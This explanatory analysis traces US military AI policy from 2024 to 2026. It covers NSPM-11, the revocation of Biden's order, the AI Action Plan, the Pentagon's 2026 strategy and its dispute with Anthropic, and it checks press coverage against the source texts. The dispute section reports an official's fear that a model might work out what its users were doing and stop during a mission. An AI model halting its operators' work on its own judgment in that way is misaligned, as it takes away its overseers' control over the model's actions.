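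The White House's *Fact Sheet* accused NSM-25 of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single vendors. The first charge has some basis in the framework, which told chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion". The second is hard to reconcile with NSM-25's text, which called for a competitive market and access to a wide range of AI systems. NSPM-11 also blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slowing adoption, while Sullivan argued the reverse. Figures on how long approvals took would help settle the matter, but neither memorandum gives any.

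NSPM-11 keeps much of the earlier approach. It requires testing, holds commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, and directs agencies to make sure systems are reliable and controllable. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change", and Jack Shanahan, the founding head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also saw no dramatic break. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disagreed, and in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) it dismissed the language on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

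EPIC has the better case on specific limits. NSPM-11 prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but its public text has no equivalent of the conditions on casualty estimates or the rule on nuclear decisions. Those limits could return in the classified annex or in a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September 2026.

### Control by vendors and the weapons directive

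The biggest change concerns AI suppliers, which NSM-25 had treated mainly as businesses to attract, protect and test. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or block its use. A company also cannot materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over limits on military use.

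Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A single disagreement would not amount to a repeated pattern, although Breaking Defense wrote that the penalty applied to any company that tried to restrict the government's use of its AI.

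How much control vendors lose will depend on their contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to implement the policy contract by contract. She was waiting to see the wording of the clauses.

NSPM-11 also gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews of it. It did not dictate the new wording or abolish the existing requirement for human judgment over the use of force. The update had to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policies, but it could range from new definitions to a different approval process. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for the more modest course of updating the definitions. Shanahan thought three months was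 enough for modest changes but too short to do a sweeping rewrite properly.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update by the deadline. The 2023 version remains in force until a new one replaces it.

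## Trump's 2025 revocation and AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation affected civilian agencies more than the Pentagon. The AI Action Plan that followed in July could only recommend changes. Defense One covered Trump's campaign pledge to repeal the order and later covered the plan, but it described several of the plan's recommendations as if they were already in force. Pentagon leaders made the bigger changes to military AI in January 2026.

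### The pledge to repeal the order

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous" and accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The Republican National Committee would not tell Nextgov/FCW, whose reporting Defense One ran, what it objected to in the order or which AI policies it supported. Trump had already promised at a rally to repeal the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The order contained little about online speech beyond a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

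The article cited an Ipsos poll from late 2023, in which over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, such as standards and tests for AI safety. Only 39% of Republicans supported making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the United States. The poll was a poor guide to what Trump would do, because people can like a measure and still dislike the president who orders it.

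Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures defended Biden's order as mostly "information gathering" that put few new burdens on companies. Without that information, he argued, officials and Congress would struggle to write good rules later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued that Biden had claimed too much authority over AI without Congress, which politicised the subject and ended bipartisan progress towards a law. Both could be right. The reports may have been useful, but because Congress had not voted for them, the next president could end them by revoking the order.

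An unnamed trade association source in the article expected repeal to change little apart from the reporting rules. Civil rights advocates expected worse effects, and David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that agencies would be "flying blind" about bias in their own systems.

### What the revocation changed

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, according to the White House's official notice to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, and the two are easy to confuse. Even a White House order from that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attributes the revocation to Order 14179.

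The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Order 14179, required three White House advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American "AI dominance", or propose doing so. Until those changes were complete, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed. The order also called for an action plan within 180 days and for revisions to the White House budget office's memos on AI.

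The trade association source's forecast held up well. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that repeal by itself "had little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed the 2023 order's tasks before Biden left office. The source was also right to make an exception for company reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports quarterly, but AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, lists the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as not finalised. Kaushik had pointed out that agencies would need a formal process to withdraw final rules, but that requirement did not protect a rule that was still only proposed.

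The source underestimated the effect on unfinished work. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies by the time Trump signed Executive Order 14179, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025).

Brody's fear has less support in the documents. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's main memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which tells agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". The memo's wording cannot show whether agencies test their systems for bias as thoroughly as before.

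Kaushik's defence of information gathering has held up best. By June 2026 the Trump administration was asking companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for testing, so officials evidently still wanted to know what those models could do.

### Why the Pentagon was less affected

The 2023 order had mostly given the Pentagon one-off tasks, such as the cyber defence pilot, with deadlines that passed in 2024. Revoking the order could not undo a finished trial or report. The Pentagon's ethical principles and its directive on autonomous weapons stayed in force because they rested on the defence secretary's authority. Biden's 2024 memorandum also stayed in force until June 2026.

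The budget office's memos had never applied to national security systems. Trump's versions kept the exemption, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025), and left AI in those systems to Pentagon guidance. A civilian agency using AI to assess benefit claims therefore had to follow Biden's memo and then wait to see what would replace it, while a Pentagon team building targeting software could continue under the department's own policies.

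The Council on Foreign Relations expected the review under Order 14179 to cover the 2024 memorandum too, because the 2023 order had called for the document. It suggested that the administration might keep most of the memorandum and cut only the regulatory or reporting requirements, since its purpose was to strengthen American leadership in AI.

### Defense One on the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Five of its recommendations concern the Pentagon's internal workings, and Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) covered four of them:

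- a "virtual proving ground" for testing AI and autonomous systems;
- priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency;
- programmes to train Pentagon staff in AI;
- AI research and teaching at the senior military colleges.

The article described the colleges more accurately than Breaking Defense, which called them "war colleges". Senior military colleges, such as the Citadel, are universities with large cadet programmes, while war colleges teach experienced officers. Defense One also suggested that AI training could help veterans find work, which the plan's section on the Pentagon does not mention.

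The fifth recommendation, which Defense One left out, is to list the Pentagon work most suitable for automation and, once AI can do a task successfully, to make the switch permanent "as quickly as practicable". Breaking Defense noted that this could cover military planning as well as office work. The omission was surprising because Defense One's readers include many Pentagon staff and contractors.

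The article's wording was often firmer than that of the plan itself, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025):

| Subject | Defense One | Text of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Proving ground | The plan "directs the Pentagon to build" one | Recommends establishing one, starting with a study of its requirements |
| Computing in an emergency | The plan "grants" priority access | Recommends agreements with companies to "codify priority access" |
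| Location of advanced chips | The plan "imposes tracking requirements" | Recommends that officials "explore" location checks |
| Chinese surveillance equipment | The plan takes steps to monitor it and restrict imports | Recommends testing adversaries' AI for weaknesses such as backdoors, with no import limits on such equipment |

The error about computing matters most to the military. If the plan had granted priority access, the Pentagon could already put its work ahead of a cloud company's other customers in a war. Under the actual recommendation, it would first have to negotiate with the companies. The plan does not define an emergency or say whether companies would receive compensation for displacing other customers. Defense One did quote the phrase "codify priority access" later in the sentence containing the error, so an attentive reader could have noticed the difference.

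Defense One explained well why the Pentagon needed the proving ground. The Pentagon had tried AI in exercises, including some that pitted AI pilots against human ones, but had no continuous virtual environment for testing. But it is similarly unclear what the White House wanted built. "Virtual" suggests a simulation, while the instruction to study "geographic" requirements suggests a physical site. Breaking Defense asked the White House which it meant and received no immediate answer.

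Location checks would help officials confirm that advanced chips had not ended up in countries under export controls. Planned controls can take a long time to become regulations. In late February 2026 officials circulated a draft chip-export rule under the heading "AI Action Plan Implementation", but the entry disappeared from the government's tracking system in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft concerned export licences rather than location checks.

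Defense One treated the plan's recommendations as orders, and so did DefenseScoop, which wrote in *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) that the plan "directs" the Pentagon. Breaking Defense stated that the plan only makes recommendations. Defense One also confusingly called the plan "the act" and "the bill", which are terms for legislation.

Defense One also found the plan's call for a "global alliance" on AI somewhat surprising, given Trump's dislike of multilateral alliances. It is less surprising in light of the plan's text, which describes the alliance mainly as a way to get allies to adopt American-style export controls and warns against relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies. The plan also suggests tariffs as one way to get partners to comply.

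### Praise and objections

Defense One wrote that some "military and technical experts" approved of the plan, but it quoted no one from the military. The strongest praise it quoted came from the heads of two organisations it described as industry-aligned. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, which advocates for American technology companies, called the plan "a giant leap forward". Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and competition with China, called it "a critical component" for winning that competition. Bajraktari also promised to help turn it into "enduring national policy", which reflects the plan's status more realistically than the article's own wording does.

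Most of the criticism concerned state laws. The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funding, and limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules, and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called the recommendation a "workaround". It was weaker than the moratorium because a state could keep its law and risk losing money. Defense One did not mention that the plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. But the plan did not say who would decide which laws were prudent, so states had reason to worry.

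West also argued that the plan would entrench a few large AI companies, especially while the White House was cutting public research budgets. The plan does include measures to help smaller companies, such as support for openly available models and cheaper computing for startups and academics, but these would need funding that the plan itself cannot provide.

Mina Narayanan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the proposals for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. But Narayanan feared that pressure on states would discourage work that helps national security, such as setting up institutions to share information about new AI risks.

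Defense One then made its own security argument about facial recognition. Some states and cities restrict police use of the technology. The article suggested that if federal pressure led them to lift those restrictions, police might buy Chinese cameras and software, and Americans' data could end up in China.

This is possible but speculative, because federal officials would have to treat such a restriction as burdensome, the state would have to give it up rather than lose funding, and police would have to choose Chinese products that leaked data. The article offers little evidence for this beyond China's dominant market share, for which it gives no figure. The plan mentions facial recognition only once, in a complaint about Chinese influence on international standards for it. West cautiously supported the argument, calling a possible gap in protection "a concern to look into now".

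Defense One gave space to local police that it could have used for the Pentagon's other tasks. Breaking Defense reported that the plan called for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to lead work on understanding and controlling AI models, because even their developers often cannot explain the models' output. It also noted that Responsible AI had survived the change of president. The plan recommended that the Pentagon "continue to refine" its Responsible AI toolkits, many of which date from the Biden years.

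### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined Responsible AI for the Pentagon in a six-page AI strategy dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The strategy cites Order 14179 and describes itself as aligned with the AI Action Plan but, unlike the plan, gives Pentagon officials orders and deadlines. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it directs them to use models without "ideological 'tuning'" or supplier restrictions on lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

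Patrick Tucker covered the strategy in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy's seven leading projects include Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, and another that develops AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Tucker noted that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy had also promoted commercial AI, but he found the new one far more specific.

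The headline went too far, because the strategy does not mention the Pentagon's ethical principles but does not revoke them. In February Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said they still applied, as Tucker reported in Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026). That may not settle the matter, because the strategy also orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it.

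Tucker's January article also contains two smaller errors. It assigns the contract language to Michael's office, but the strategy assigns it to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. It describes the existing standard for autonomous weapons as "meaningful human control", but the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tucker's worry that commanders might interpret the standard differently applies to either phrase.

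The article does not mention the strategy's monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements not set by law and may be the strategy's most important change to oversight. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". A Pentagon directive, not a statute, requires the senior review of autonomous weapons, so the board might be able to waive it, although the strategy does not address this. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, raised the related problem of how the military would establish that an AI system's results were accurate enough to use in decisions.

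### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded $200 million contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael later said it had signed them "without a lot of specificity". Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denied wanting to do either, but insisted that it, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow.

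In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), Tucker reported that Michael feared a model might work out what its users were doing and stop during a mission. Anthropic's executives replied that limits were necessary because AI was unpredictable, and that they could not guarantee Claude would act safely in lethal operations without meaningful human supervision. The AI Action Plan had also warned that unpredictable models were hard to use where lives were at stake.

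Pentagon officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop its limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that Claude was essential. The second threat went further than Biden's use of the act to collect information from AI companies, which some Republicans had opposed in 2024.

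Claude was then the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Tucker's sources expected the military to need at least three months to regain access to a comparable tool, and perhaps a year or more to replace Claude fully. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, later estimated that certifying a replacement would take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump nevertheless ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

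By May the Pentagon had made deals with eight AI developers that accepted "all lawful use cases". Michael promised never again to depend on one supplier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). By then Anthropic had sued the Pentagon and other agencies for declaring it a national-security risk, and a judge had ordered the White House to stop telling agencies to remove the company's products while the case continued. By September the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service offered Grok and ChatGPT but not Claude, according to Fortune (2026), though this does not show whether either had taken over Claude's classified work.
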